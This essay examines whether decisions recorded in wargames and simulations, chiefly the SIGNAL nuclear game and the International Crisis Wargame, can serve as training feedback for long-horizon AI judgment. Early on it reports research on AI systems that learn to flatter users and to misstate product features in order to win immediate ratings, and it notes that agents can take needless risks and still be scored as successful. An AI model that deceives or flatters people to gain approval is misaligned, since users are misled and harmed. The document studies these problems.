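# Can Decisions Made in Games and Simulations Supply Reliable Feedback for Long-Horizon AI Judgment?

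## Why long-horizon decisions lack feedback, and what a recorded game offers

Long-horizon judgment means choosing well when the main consequences arrive long after the choice. Governments and company directors need it, and AI developers now want it from their systems. *CEO-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests AI agents in a simulated business where mistakes surface late, through lost customers and a damaged reputation. Training an AI system requires some signal that separates good answers from bad ones, and long-horizon decisions supply very little of it. One possible substitute is the wargame, a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face consequences under rules or an umpire. Wargames and other strategy games fit years of decisions into hours and leave a record of every move.

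When a neighbour moves troops up to a disputed border, an adviser, human or AI, might recommend that the government partially mobilise and offer talks. The advice is good only if the border holds, the neighbour does not return with a larger force, and the mobilisation does no lasting damage to relations. These outcomes take years to show, even if the troops go home within a month and the advice looks successful.

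One way to get feedback on long-horizon decisions is to wait for the outcomes, but this is slow. In 1997 Philip Tetlock's team asked 34 forecasters how likely certain borders were to change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 25-year forecasts could not be checked until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change by then, including Russia–Ukraine. Forty results in 25 years is very little training data. Each result is also weak evidence about the choices behind it, because nobody can see what would have happened if, for example, a country had not mobilised. A crisis also contains many decisions, and the final outcome does not show which of them produced it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic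 AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI agents, adds that an agent can take needless risks and still complete its task, and a simple measure of success will not penalise it.

The alternative is to ask a knowledgeable person to rate the advice when it is given. But on questions about borders, the nine forecasters who had written about secession, civil war or boundary disputes did no better than the other 25. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.097, against 0.092 for the non-specialists, where zero is perfect. The samples were small, and specialists in nuclear proliferation did beat non-specialists on their own subject. Expert ratings are therefore not always worthless, but they are hard to trust before anyone has checked them.

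Raters also respond to how advice feels. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on a simulated customer's ratings at the end of each conversation, and another on ratings given after the simulated customer had seen how the purchase turned out. They then tested both on 200 people choosing products whose features only the chatbot could see. People rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 when the conversation ended, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. Its regret rate was 64 per cent, against 23 per cent for the chatbot trained on later ratings. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings had assured a customer that two products had a feature that neither had.

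Other experiments found similar results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain gave people one of four versions of the same chatbot. When a simulated user pushed back, the version told to put accuracy above agreement scored 81.9 per cent on a test of truthfulness, against 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions. But participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. People rating advice on a border also can't soon find out whether it worked, as a shopper can with a product.

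### How an AI model learns from feedback

A policy is a rule, learned or written, that maps situations to actions. A chatbot is a policy because it maps questions to answers, and a chess program is also a policy. Training changes the policy, usually using demonstrations, human ratings or outcomes.

When a model learns from demonstrations, people write good answers or make good moves, and training makes the model more likely to produce the same. The demonstrator's answer is the label, the answer attached to a training example. When the demonstrations are players' recorded moves, the method is called imitation learning. Nobody has to judge whether a move was wise, so the model learns the players' mistakes along with their skill.

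Ratings usually come next. People find it easier to compare two answers than to give either an absolute score, as *RLNVR* (2025) notes, so developers collect comparisons. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains as a way to save on human labour. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and the standard formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

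P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal numbers give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. From then on, the reward model replaces the people. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The score is called the reward, and it is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In the simulated training runs of Liang and colleagues, satisfaction with the chatbot rose steadily while the real value of its advice fell.

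Rewarding a model based on outcomes removes the need for a rater. In mathematics and programming, a model can be rewarded only when a checker confirms that its answer is right. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as a guard against models that exploit a flawed reward model, but one limited to tasks that are easy to check. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to world events. Their model read news up to a cut-off date and gave a probability *p* that something would happen. The reward was log *p* if it did and log(1 − *p*) if it did not, so a forecast of 90 per cent scored −0.11 when right and −2.30 when wrong. After training on 5,120 resolved questions, the model's Brier score on a separate set of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. This is about as clean as feedback from real events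 gets, but the events resolved within days or weeks, and the model only had to predict them, not choose what anyone should do.

Where no outcome is available, developers often turn to a judge model, an AI model trained or prompted to rate or compare decisions or situations. It is cheap to run and can work continuously. Turtel and colleagues object that such a judge only re-examines information the model being judged already had, and can pass on its own biases. A game is attractive because it adds a simulated future to that information, as the hindsight chatbot did. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes help even when they are inaccurate, provided the chatbot's answer cannot influence the prediction. But they concede that complicated, multi-stage situations will need a richer simulation than theirs, and a border crisis is certainly such a situation.

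### Kinds of simulated play

Every game needs adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. Rules, a computer or a human umpire can do this. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how freely the players can invent moves and, separately, how freely the adjudicator can invent results.

In board and computer strategy games such as chess, Go and *Civilization*, players choose from a fixed set of moves and the rules determine what each move does, so a computer can play enormous numbers of games against itself. Some game worlds also last a very long time. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a research partnership with the maker of *EVE Online*, a game in which the consequences of players' decisions have accumulated over decades.

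Rule-based wargames apply the same strictness to a military problem. In the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of the 1820s, tables and dice determined the damage a cannon did to a line of infantry. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still call adjudication rigid when it follows the rules, free when it follows the umpire's judgement, and semi-rigid when the umpire may overrule the rules.

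A crisis simulation is a wargame about political and military decisions in an emergency, usually played by teams in assigned roles. Players can propose nearly anything, so an umpire, often a group of organisers called the white cell, has to decide whether each action works. This gives the umpire great power over the record. Epstein tested part of this problem by having AI judges rule twice on the same 378 scripted actions with the same dice rolls. On the second run, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed when the judges could only adjust a number from the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 per cent when they set the number themselves. The test measured the judges' consistency, not whether their rulings were right.

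Role-play emphasizes speaking and bargaining as somebody else, and may involve hardly any adjudication. Model United Nations is a familiar example. In RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), Yuna Huh Wong recalls a State Department official who played a foreign government and grew visibly angry at the United States, her own employer. Wong considers this kind of immersion part of what separates a game from a panel of experts. She also looks for at least two opposing sides, each with an equal chance to affect the result. Without them, she would call the event planning.

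The purpose of a game matters as much as its form. Some games are for teaching, and their records are full of beginners' errors. In others, officials and experts play through a possible crisis to find out what they would need to know, or to discover problems nobody had thought of. A game that tests a hypothesis has stricter requirements. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) gives the example of hypersonic missiles. To learn whether the missiles make nuclear war more likely, a researcher would randomly assign players to games with and without them, hold everything else constant and run each version many times. Most wargames are run only once, so each shows just one way a crisis could go, and Wong warns that the same players might reach a different outcome if they played again.

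### What the record contains

A recorded game can provide four things useful for training or checking an AI system. The simplest is the moves, which can serve directly as labels for imitation learning.

An analyst can also infer a player's values from her moves. A player who repeatedly gives up territory to keep an ally presumably values the alliance highly, and a developer could build that preference into a reward. But the inference is fragile because it assumes that the player understood the trade and was pursuing the game's goal, when she may have been bored or curious to see what would happen.

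Outcomes can also be used to label a position or a decision as good or bad, but somebody has to choose which outcome to count. In the computer game *Freeciv*, the current score often doesn't match the eventual result, and *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes training a judge model on what happened when saved games were continued. Outcomes also depend on the adjudicator. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AI judges, 40 of the 378 outcomes changed, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, so a summary of the results would have hidden most of the difference.

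Finally, players can state their reasons in team discussions, written orders or the debriefing. Wargamers tend to value these reasons highly. PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a Hoover Institution explainer, says that the main value of wargames is understanding why people chose as they did, and that games do not predict what will happen in a conflict. Stated reasons would help a judge model tell a sound decision from a lucky one. But people revise their reasons afterwards, so those stated before the result was known are more reliable.

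### Three questions for every game

Whether any of this amounts to good feedback depends on three questions:

- Do players act as they would in reality?
- Are those actions good in the long run?
- Does a system trained or judged on them do better outside the game?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Suppose a foreign ministry runs forty games of the border crisis, each covering eight months. In thirty of them the players mobilise at once, which is about as often as real cabinets did according to the archives. The play is realistic, but mobilising may still be poor policy if it gains an advantage that month and leads to a larger war six years later. A model that imitates the players will recommend mobilising anyway.

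The model can still fail even if the players hold back and negotiate, as real cabinets do, and such restraint has in fact kept similar borders quiet for decades. In all forty games the umpire had the neighbour keep its word, so the model has no example of a broken agreement. It therefore recommends the same restraint to a government whose neighbour has just broken one.

Social scientists distinguish three kinds of validity. Internal validity is how securely a study shows that one thing caused another within the study, and random assignment and repeated play are meant to strengthen it. External validity is how far a finding holds outside the study that produced it. Ecological validity is how closely the game's situation, and behaviour in it, resemble the real setting of interest. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) lists it among the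 attractions of wargames. The psychologist Egon Brunswik originally coined "ecological validity" for the correlation between a sensory cue and the object it indicates, and *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) calls the modern usage too vague to be of much help.

Predictive validity is how well results in a game or test match a later real outcome. A game can look lifelike and still lack predictive validity. Checking for it requires real outcomes, which for borders means waiting years, the delay the game was supposed to avoid. But checking requires far fewer outcomes than training does. The forty border questions from 1997 would be enough for a rough test of a game, whereas Turtel and colleagues needed thousands of resolved events to train one forecaster.

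## SIGNAL: what players of an online nuclear game were playing for

Nuclear war offers even less feedback than a border dispute. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so in 1945, when no other country had any. Governments still have to decide which weapons to build. In 2018 the United States announced plans for a new low-yield warhead, and strategists disagreed about whether it would make nuclear war less likely. Supporters argued that a smaller weapon makes a threat to retaliate more believable, so an enemy is less likely to start a conflict. Critics argued that a weapon that harms fewer civilians is more tempting to use. They added that an enemy who detects an incoming missile cannot tell how large its warhead is, and may assume it is a large one.

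Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands) to gather missing data on nuclear use. Researchers at UC Berkeley and several US national laboratories had built the online wargame. Reddie and Goldblum also asked a similar question in a survey. Adding smaller nuclear weapons sharply raised support for nuclear use in the survey, but made almost no difference in the game.

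### How a game of SIGNAL works

Three players each run a fictional country, Green, Purple or Orange, on a map of hexagonal tiles. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but starts with slightly better resources and a bonus point. The designers avoided real countries because players bring their knowledge of them into the game. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports that in testing, people treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labeled.

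The game lasts five rounds, and the players know this from the start. Each round has a signalling phase, an action phase and an upkeep phase, which *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail.

In the signalling phase, players place up to twelve tokens on tiles where they might act, and lay up to eight action cards face down. A player who uses the full allowance has more tokens than cards, so some of the tokens must be bluffs. Each card costs a little money even if the player never uses it. The back of a card shows only whether it is a nuclear, conventional or building card. Meanwhile, players trade, threaten and make promises in a chat window. If Purple puts a token on Green's coast and lays down a nuclear card, Green can see that a strike there is possible but can't tell whether it will happen. Green might offer Purple some oil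 to withdraw the card.

In the action phase, players take turns in a random order. On each turn, a player either passes or pairs one card with one token to carry out an action. Conventional attacks can fail, but a high-yield nuclear weapon always hits its target and permanently removes six tiles from the map. A low-yield weapon removes one tile, and an electromagnetic-pulse weapon disables the buildings on a tile for one round. In the upkeep phase, the software adds up income and food, makes any player who cannot feed their population give up buildings, and updates the scores.

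Players score points for the value of their infrastructure, for the resources they control and for keeping their home territory. The three goals are worth the same number of points, and a player's score on each depends on how the other two players are doing. The player with the highest score after round five wins. Players don't have to fight, and Reddie and Goldblum saw them propose agreements not to use nuclear weapons first, offer nuclear protection to others, and make and break alliances.

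Some players were a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. Others came from a Berkeley social science laboratory or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players watched a short video, completed a tutorial and answered questions about themselves, then played for about an hour. Researchers at RAND had objected that only experts' play is informative. Reddie replied in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that the RAND researchers had no data to show this.

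According to *SIGNAL Post-Mortem* (Whetzel, 2020), only about 430 of the 900 games played over six months were usable. Reddie and Goldblum kept only games that lasted at least three full rounds and that nobody left early. Excluding the other games could bias the results in either direction. The remaining games would understate how often nuclear strikes happened if players tended to quit after a strike on their country, and overstate it if players tended to quit because little was happening.

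### Different answers from the game and the survey

The final data covered 425 games. In 209 of them, the control games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216 they also had low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. Reddie and Goldblum recorded whether anyone used a nuclear weapon of any kind, and fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here *p* is the probability that a game sees nuclear use, and *x* is 1 if the extra weapons are present and 0 if they are not. The constant b₀ is estimated at 0.981, and b₁, the effect of the extra weapons, at 0.021 with a standard error of 0.218. For a control game, *p* is 1 / (1 + e^−0.981), or 72.7 per cent. Adding 0.021 to b₀ gives 73.1 per cent for games with the extra weapons. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty, as the data are compatible with a change of about eight or nine percentage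 points in either direction.

In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of a fictional state during a worsening crisis. First an adversary planned a military base in a nearby country, then a cyber attack came from an unknown source, and finally the respondents faced a nuclear threat. Half of them, like their adversary, had only high-yield nuclear weapons, while the other half also had low-yield ones. In the first group, 33 per cent recommended nuclear use, compared with 64 per cent in the second. The coefficient this time was 1.316, with a standard error of 0.293.

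The article's text gives this coefficient as 1.136 and describes the second group as about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons. The figure in its table is correct, because counts of 34 and 67 people out of 104 reproduce both it and its standard error exactly. The table's figure means the second group's odds of using nuclear weapons were 3.7 times the first group's, and its probability was roughly double.

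The table below converts the main coefficients into percentages and counts.

| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons added | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% (152 of 209) | 73% (158 of 216) | 0.021 (0.218) |
| Game: any nuclear use before the last round | 61% (127 of 209) | 66% (142 of 216) | 0.214 (0.202) |
| Survey: nuclear use recommended | 33% (34 of 104) | 64% (67 of 104) | 1.316 (0.293) |
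| Survey: nuclear use ranked first | 9% (9 of 104) | 15% (16 of 104) | 0.652 (0.442) |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the game and the survey, because the 95 per cent ranges for the two effects do not overlap. But the 33 per cent and the 73 per cent measure different things. Survey respondents could recommend as many policies as they liked, and anyone who included a nuclear option counted as recommending nuclear use. Very few made it their first choice, and when only first choices are counted, the effect of the smaller weapons is no longer statistically significant. In the game, a player had to use the weapon, but each game had two armed players and five rounds, and a single strike by either player was enough for the game to count as one with nuclear use.

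Survey respondents and players also chose different weapons. When smaller weapons were available, the share of survey respondents recommending a high-yield strike fell from 33 to 20 per cent, so some apparently saw the smaller weapon as a milder substitute. At least one player still used a high-yield weapon in 69 per cent of the games where smaller ones were available. Reddie and Goldblum report a slight shift towards the smaller weapons in the game too, but it is well within the margin of error. The two groups probably differed because a survey respondent pictures a city, while a player sees that one card removes six tiles and another removes one.

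The article also analyses the 850 nuclear-armed players individually, but this is not a second test. The constant and coefficient for nuclear use are the same as those for whole games, and the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is exactly doubled. This would happen if the analysis counted both armed players as having used a nuclear weapon whenever either of them did. These figures therefore cannot show how many people chose to use one.

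### The endgame effect

An endgame effect occurs when players change their behaviour because they know that no later round can punish or reward them. A SIGNAL player who launches a surprise attack in round two gives the victim three more rounds to retaliate, but a victim attacked in round five can respond only with cards already on the table.

The problem can spread to earlier rounds. If everyone expects attacks in round five, nobody gains much by keeping a promise in round four, which weakens the reason to keep one in round three. Perfectly rational players would follow this reasoning, called backward induction, all the way to the first round. Real players seldom do, but Letchford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people played more like perfectly rational players as the end approached. The team still fixed the number of rounds because the board-game version had to fit into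 events of a set length.

Reddie and Goldblum tested for a last-round effect by discarding the last round of every game. Nuclear use fell from 73 to 61 per cent in the control games and from 73 to 66 per cent in the games with smaller weapons. The coefficient rose from 0.021 to 0.214. This suggests that last-round attacks may have hidden a real effect of the smaller weapons. Players with only high-yield weapons may have been more reluctant to use them while others could retaliate, and then used them in the last round, when no one could.

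However, the estimate is only about one standard error from zero. If the smaller weapons had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big almost three times in ten. The change in the coefficient also depends on the few games in which nuclear weapons appeared only in the last round: 25 control games and 16 of the others. A later set of slides, *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023), takes the same comparison as a sign that the null result holds with or without the last round. Both readings fit the data, and telling which is right would require more games.

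The last round also explains less of the nuclear use than one might expect, because most players who used nuclear weapons did so while others could still retaliate. Players had used them in 269 of the 425 games before the last round began. In 41 of the other 156 games, or 26 per cent, players first used them in the last round. A constant risk of about 22 per cent in each of four earlier rounds would have produced the 269. The comparison is rough because some games stopped before round five and the groups still at peace by then were probably the more peaceful ones.

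Dropping the last round does not entirely remove the endgame effect either, since players in round four knew round five was coming. A game that might end after any round would be a better test and closer to the position of a government, which has to live with its neighbours after a crisis and never knows which encounter will be the last.

An online fantasy game provides some evidence of what people do when their world is about to end. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 275 million actions by 81,174 players in an 11-week trial of *ArcheAge*, after which the company deleted every character and possession. Violence did not become widespread. Murders, which the game defines as killings of players of one's own race, became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the trial, but only 334 players committed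 one in the final two weeks. Chat among friends and teammates stayed at least as cheerful as before. On their last day, players did less to advance their characters, completing fewer quests and gaining fewer levels than usual.

Some players left before the trial ended. They too stopped improving their characters on their last day, so the cause was probably the end of their own time in the game rather than the end of the game world. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions that early leavers did more often on their last day, but 48th among those who stayed to the end. Kang and colleagues suggest that players who stayed felt more loyal to the game. But players chose when to leave, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

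The study therefore gives little support to the idea that people turn violent as soon as punishment disappears. But *ArcheAge* had no winner, and nobody gained anything by being ahead when the company deleted the characters, whereas SIGNAL's players were playing for their score after round five. *ArcheAge* may thus understate how aggressively people finish a competitive game. The study does show that people stop investing when the game has no future, which is a serious problem for any game meant to teach long-horizon judgment.

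### Points, pay and the lack of real loss

The scoring gives players a reason to use nuclear weapons even when they expect to gain no territory. Suppose Purple destroys six of Green's tiles, including a city and an iron mine. Purple has built nothing, but because the scores are relative, Green's loss of home territory, infrastructure and a resource improves Purple's position on all three goals. The attack costs about as much as other military actions and, unlike a conventional attack, cannot miss. Players also don't have to regret any deaths or answer to voters.

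Letchford and colleagues deliberately left out any automatic penalty for nuclear use because they feared it would push players away from the behaviour they wanted to study. Instead, they let players create their own rules and punishments. This makes sense in a study of how players deter one another, but it also pushes players toward nuclear use, because the only deterrent is what two strangers might do in the next half hour. A real leader who orders a nuclear strike also has to reckon with the dead, the fallout and the reaction of allies, even if the victim cannot strike back.

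It is unclear whether using nuclear weapons was good play, even judged by points. Reddie and Goldblum analysed who used the weapons, but not whether using them helped anyone win. The three countries won about equally often online. In a small number of board games, Orange, the country without nuclear weapons, won considerably more often than the other two. Orange may have benefited from its rivals destroying each other, but its extra resources and bonus point could also explain the difference.

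Letchford and colleagues describe players who were not trying to win. Some worked for a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, some provoked others for fun, and some used nuclear weapons at random. Values inferred from these players' moves would be badly wrong.

Pay could change behaviour too, although Reddie and Goldblum's article does not report what players earned. A flat fee gives a Mechanical Turk worker a reason to finish quickly and think little. A bonus for winning encourages more careful play, but it also gives the player more reason to play for points. Either way, losing a city costs a player at most a few dollars.

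To find out how much real stakes matter, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave more than 200 students and business school staff ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize rose from one in ten in the first choice to certainty in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the safer lottery four times, but participants took it 5.2 times on average.

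The researchers then multiplied the prizes by as much as 90, so that the largest was $346.50. People took the safer lottery 5.3 times when the large prizes were imaginary, about as often as before, and 7.2 times when they were real. Their choices over imaginary prizes did not predict that they would become far more cautious with real money at stake.

Only 18 people played for the largest prizes, and critics pointed out that everyone had made the real high-stakes choices after the others, so practice might have affected those choices. Holt and Laury responded with a new experiment, published in 2005, in which each person faced only one set of prizes. The main finding held up. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying imaginary prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. Other research on incentives in risk experiments has produced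 mixed results, but making small prizes real made almost no difference here, so paying SIGNAL players a few dollars would probably not have changed much.

Holt and Laury's lottery experiment does not establish that real leaders are more cautious than players, or that the game and the survey therefore overstate nuclear use, though both may well be true. Their subjects could see which option was safer, whereas a leader who expects an attack might think that striking first is safer. The experiment does show that people can misjudge how they would act when a lot is at stake. That is a reason not to treat an imagined nuclear decision, whether in a game or a questionnaire, as a forecast of a real one.

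### Whether either answer could serve as a label

Reddie, Booth and colleagues, who designed SIGNAL, believe that games have an advantage over surveys. They argue that surveys are short, that respondents face few consequences, and that people tend to answer in line with their ideals. A survey respondent also has no opponent. In a game, another person reacts to each move and the player has to deal with the result. They concede that these consequences matter only as much as players care about the outcome, and they see competition as a way to make players care.

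This is a good argument that players meant their moves, but a weaker one that leaders would make the same moves. A player may care about winning SIGNAL, discover that nuclear weapons help, and use them after careful thought. The more absorbed such players are, the better the record shows how people play under these rules, but their absorption doesn't make the rules more realistic. Survey respondents have no points to chase, but they can recommend a nuclear strike without facing any consequences, and the recommendation may be one item on a long list.

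A developer training a model to advise a defence ministry on new warheads might need a label for the question "Will adding low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely?" Nuclear use was much more likely with these weapons in the survey, but they had no detectable effect in the game. Reddie and Goldblum write that they would ideally have checked the game against real events, but there were none to use, so they compared it with a survey. Even if the two had agreed, they might have shared the same flaw, since nobody had anything real to lose in either. Because they disagree, at least one must be a poor guide to real arsenals, and the data don't show which. Goldblum told Popular Science that the mismatch should make other researchers cautious, because each tool probably has biases that affect how people behave.

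The rate of nuclear use in the game would be an even worse label than the effect of the smaller weapons. We cannot learn from history since 1945 what low-yield warheads do, but we can learn how serious crises between nuclear-armed states ended. None, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999, ended in nuclear use. A forecaster trained on SIGNAL would expect nuclear use in about 73 per cent of such crises. Under the logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues used for world events, that forecast scores −1.31 each time a crisis ends without nuclear use, while a forecast of 2 per cent scores −0.02.

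SIGNAL's creators did not design it for such forecasts. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, write that the aim is to find out how behaviour changes when conditions change, not to predict behaviour. They add that internal validity does not require players to act as they would in reality. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the paper also proposes using the data to train machine-learning models of conflict, and for that purpose the resemblance to reality does matter. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest combining many game records with a few real conflicts, weighting the two differently and correcting for the game's biases. This might work for ordinary border clashes, but for nuclear use we lack the real cases that would show how much to correct. Three years later, Reinhardt and colleagues still listed how to validate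 wargames as a key open question.

Using the moves or the scores as labels would not avoid the problem. A model that imitated the players would learn to use nuclear weapons when the scoring rewarded it, and would also pick up the trolls' behaviour. A model rewarded for winning would learn to value a rival's losses as much as its own country's gains, because the scoring counts them equally. Survey answers have a different weakness, because they are opinions of a policy given before anyone has seen its outcome, much like the ratings that misled the shopping chatbot.

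Neither answer should therefore serve as a label for what real governments would or ought to do, but the game record could supply labels for narrower questions. The software logs the chat, the tokens and cards that players withdraw, and the actions that follow. A model could predict whether a player will keep a promise not to attack, and the record would show within minutes whether the prediction was right. The model could also learn which threats make an opponent back down. Slides from the Project on Nuclear Gaming, the group behind SIGNAL, mention an interface that lets AI agents play with or against people, so a developer could test such a model on live opponents. A high score would show that the model can read bluffs from strangers in an hour-long game. It would take a separate test to show whether the model could do the same with diplomats, but negotiations, unlike nuclear wars, happen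 often enough to provide one.

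## The International Crisis Wargame and the dispute over realism

The International Crisis Wargame grouped its players into national cabinets and had no score, whereas SIGNAL's players were strangers competing online for points. More than half of the wargame's players described themselves as senior professionals with at least fifteen years' experience. Even when an enemy army had invaded their country, only 9 per cent of the teams used nuclear weapons, while at least one player used them in 73 per cent of SIGNAL games.

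In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used the game to study how cyber weapons affect the risk of nuclear war. They focused on nuclear command and control, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to missiles. A government that expects hackers to cut these networks might fire its missiles while it still can, or it might hold back because it is unsure whether its orders would get through. A government that can hack its enemy's networks might feel safe enough to attack. Real cases are too rare and too secret to show which reaction is most likely.

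The researchers ran the game twelve times over two years, with 580 players in 115 teams. The teams played at the US Naval War College, at Sandia National Laboratories, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons.

### One cabinet and one move

Organisers randomly assigned players to teams of four to six, and the players chose roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. Each team governed Our State, a nuclear power with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declares the region its own. It threatens to defend the region by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and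 considers being the first to use them.

For each scenario, the team wrote a plan describing its strategy, the actions it chose from a list of sixteen, and the outcome it wanted. Each player then filled in a survey about the reasons for these choices. The two scenarios together took about three hours.

Nobody played Other State, and no umpire decided whether a plan worked. The second scenario began the same way regardless of what a team had done in the first. All the teams therefore faced the same situations, which made their plans easy to compare, but a team that ordered air strikes never learned whether the strikes hit anything. Schneider and colleagues had worried that players with a single move would act rashly. They were partly reassured because many plans included the team's reactions to particular responses from Other State, and players who had not used their cyber weapon in the first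 scenario often said they were saving it.

In the experiment, each team learned from one handout whether it had an exploit, a way into Other State's command network that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The team learned from a second, nearly identical handout whether it had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had the same kind of access to the team's own network. Teams could have both, either or neither, which made four conditions. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and if a weak weapon had made no difference, a strong one still might have.

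### What the teams did

In the first scenario, teams mostly relied on diplomacy and sanctions while preparing their defences. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, and none launched a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 85 per cent ordered air attacks and 81 per cent a nuclear alert, but only 37 per cent invaded Other State in return. Nine per cent used nuclear weapons, all before Other State had fired any.

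| Team's cyber position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Exploit used, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | none supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | none supplied | 0% |

Some of these differences are better supported than others. Nine per cent of at most 115 teams is about ten teams. If roughly half of all teams had an exploit, the odds that all ten would have one by chance are around one in a thousand. But the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is weak evidence, because it is a difference of perhaps three teams. In the first scenario, the rate of nuclear alerts differed by about 12 percentage points between teams with and without an exploit. This is also weak evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. In the second scenario,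 almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to.

The contrast with SIGNAL is also smaller than it looks, because a team made only one decision in the second scenario, while a SIGNAL game had ten opportunities for nuclear use. If each opportunity carried an independent 9 per cent chance, 61 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The comparison is rough because the real opportunities were neither independent nor alike.

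### What their reasons added

Almost no evidence supported the fear that hacking would provoke a desperate first strike. No team cited the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would work.

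Those teams and the ones with no cyber handicap look the same in the table because neither group used nuclear weapons, but their reasons suggest they would behave differently later. A team that holds back because it doubts its own missiles may stop holding back once engineers repair the network, while a team that wants to avoid killing millions has no such reason to change. A model trained only on the choices couldn't tell these two kinds of restraint apart.

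The written plans also show dangers that a count of nuclear strikes would miss. To get around the vulnerability, some teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or decided to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if Other State merely succeeded in attacking the command network. None of this counts as nuclear use, so a reward for avoiding nuclear use would give these teams a full score even though their plans made an accidental war more likely.

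Teams with an exploit mostly said they used it to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Thirty-nine of them included the cyber attack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players considered hacking less provocative than bombing because it was covert. Other State might still have found it provocative, since a government that suddenly loses contact with its missiles may conclude that an attack has begun.

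Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. But the handout had told these teams that the exploit would very probably succeed, so it was reasonable to believe it. More than 30 per cent of the teams with no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which is better evidence of overconfidence. Even that shows only that the players were confident, because the game had no umpire or opponent to show whether they were wrong.

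In the surveys, one player acting as head of state also reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A survey of individuals would have counted this player as a vote for a nuclear strike, but the game recorded the cabinet's refusal.

### An old argument about what games are for

Wargamers disagree about the value of this kind of evidence. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of political wargaming at the RAND Corporation, traces the dispute to the mid-1950s, when two RAND departments built rival versions of a Cold War game. The mathematicians needed to turn human behaviour into numbers for game theory tables, but failed. The social scientists produced a role-playing game that universities adopted.

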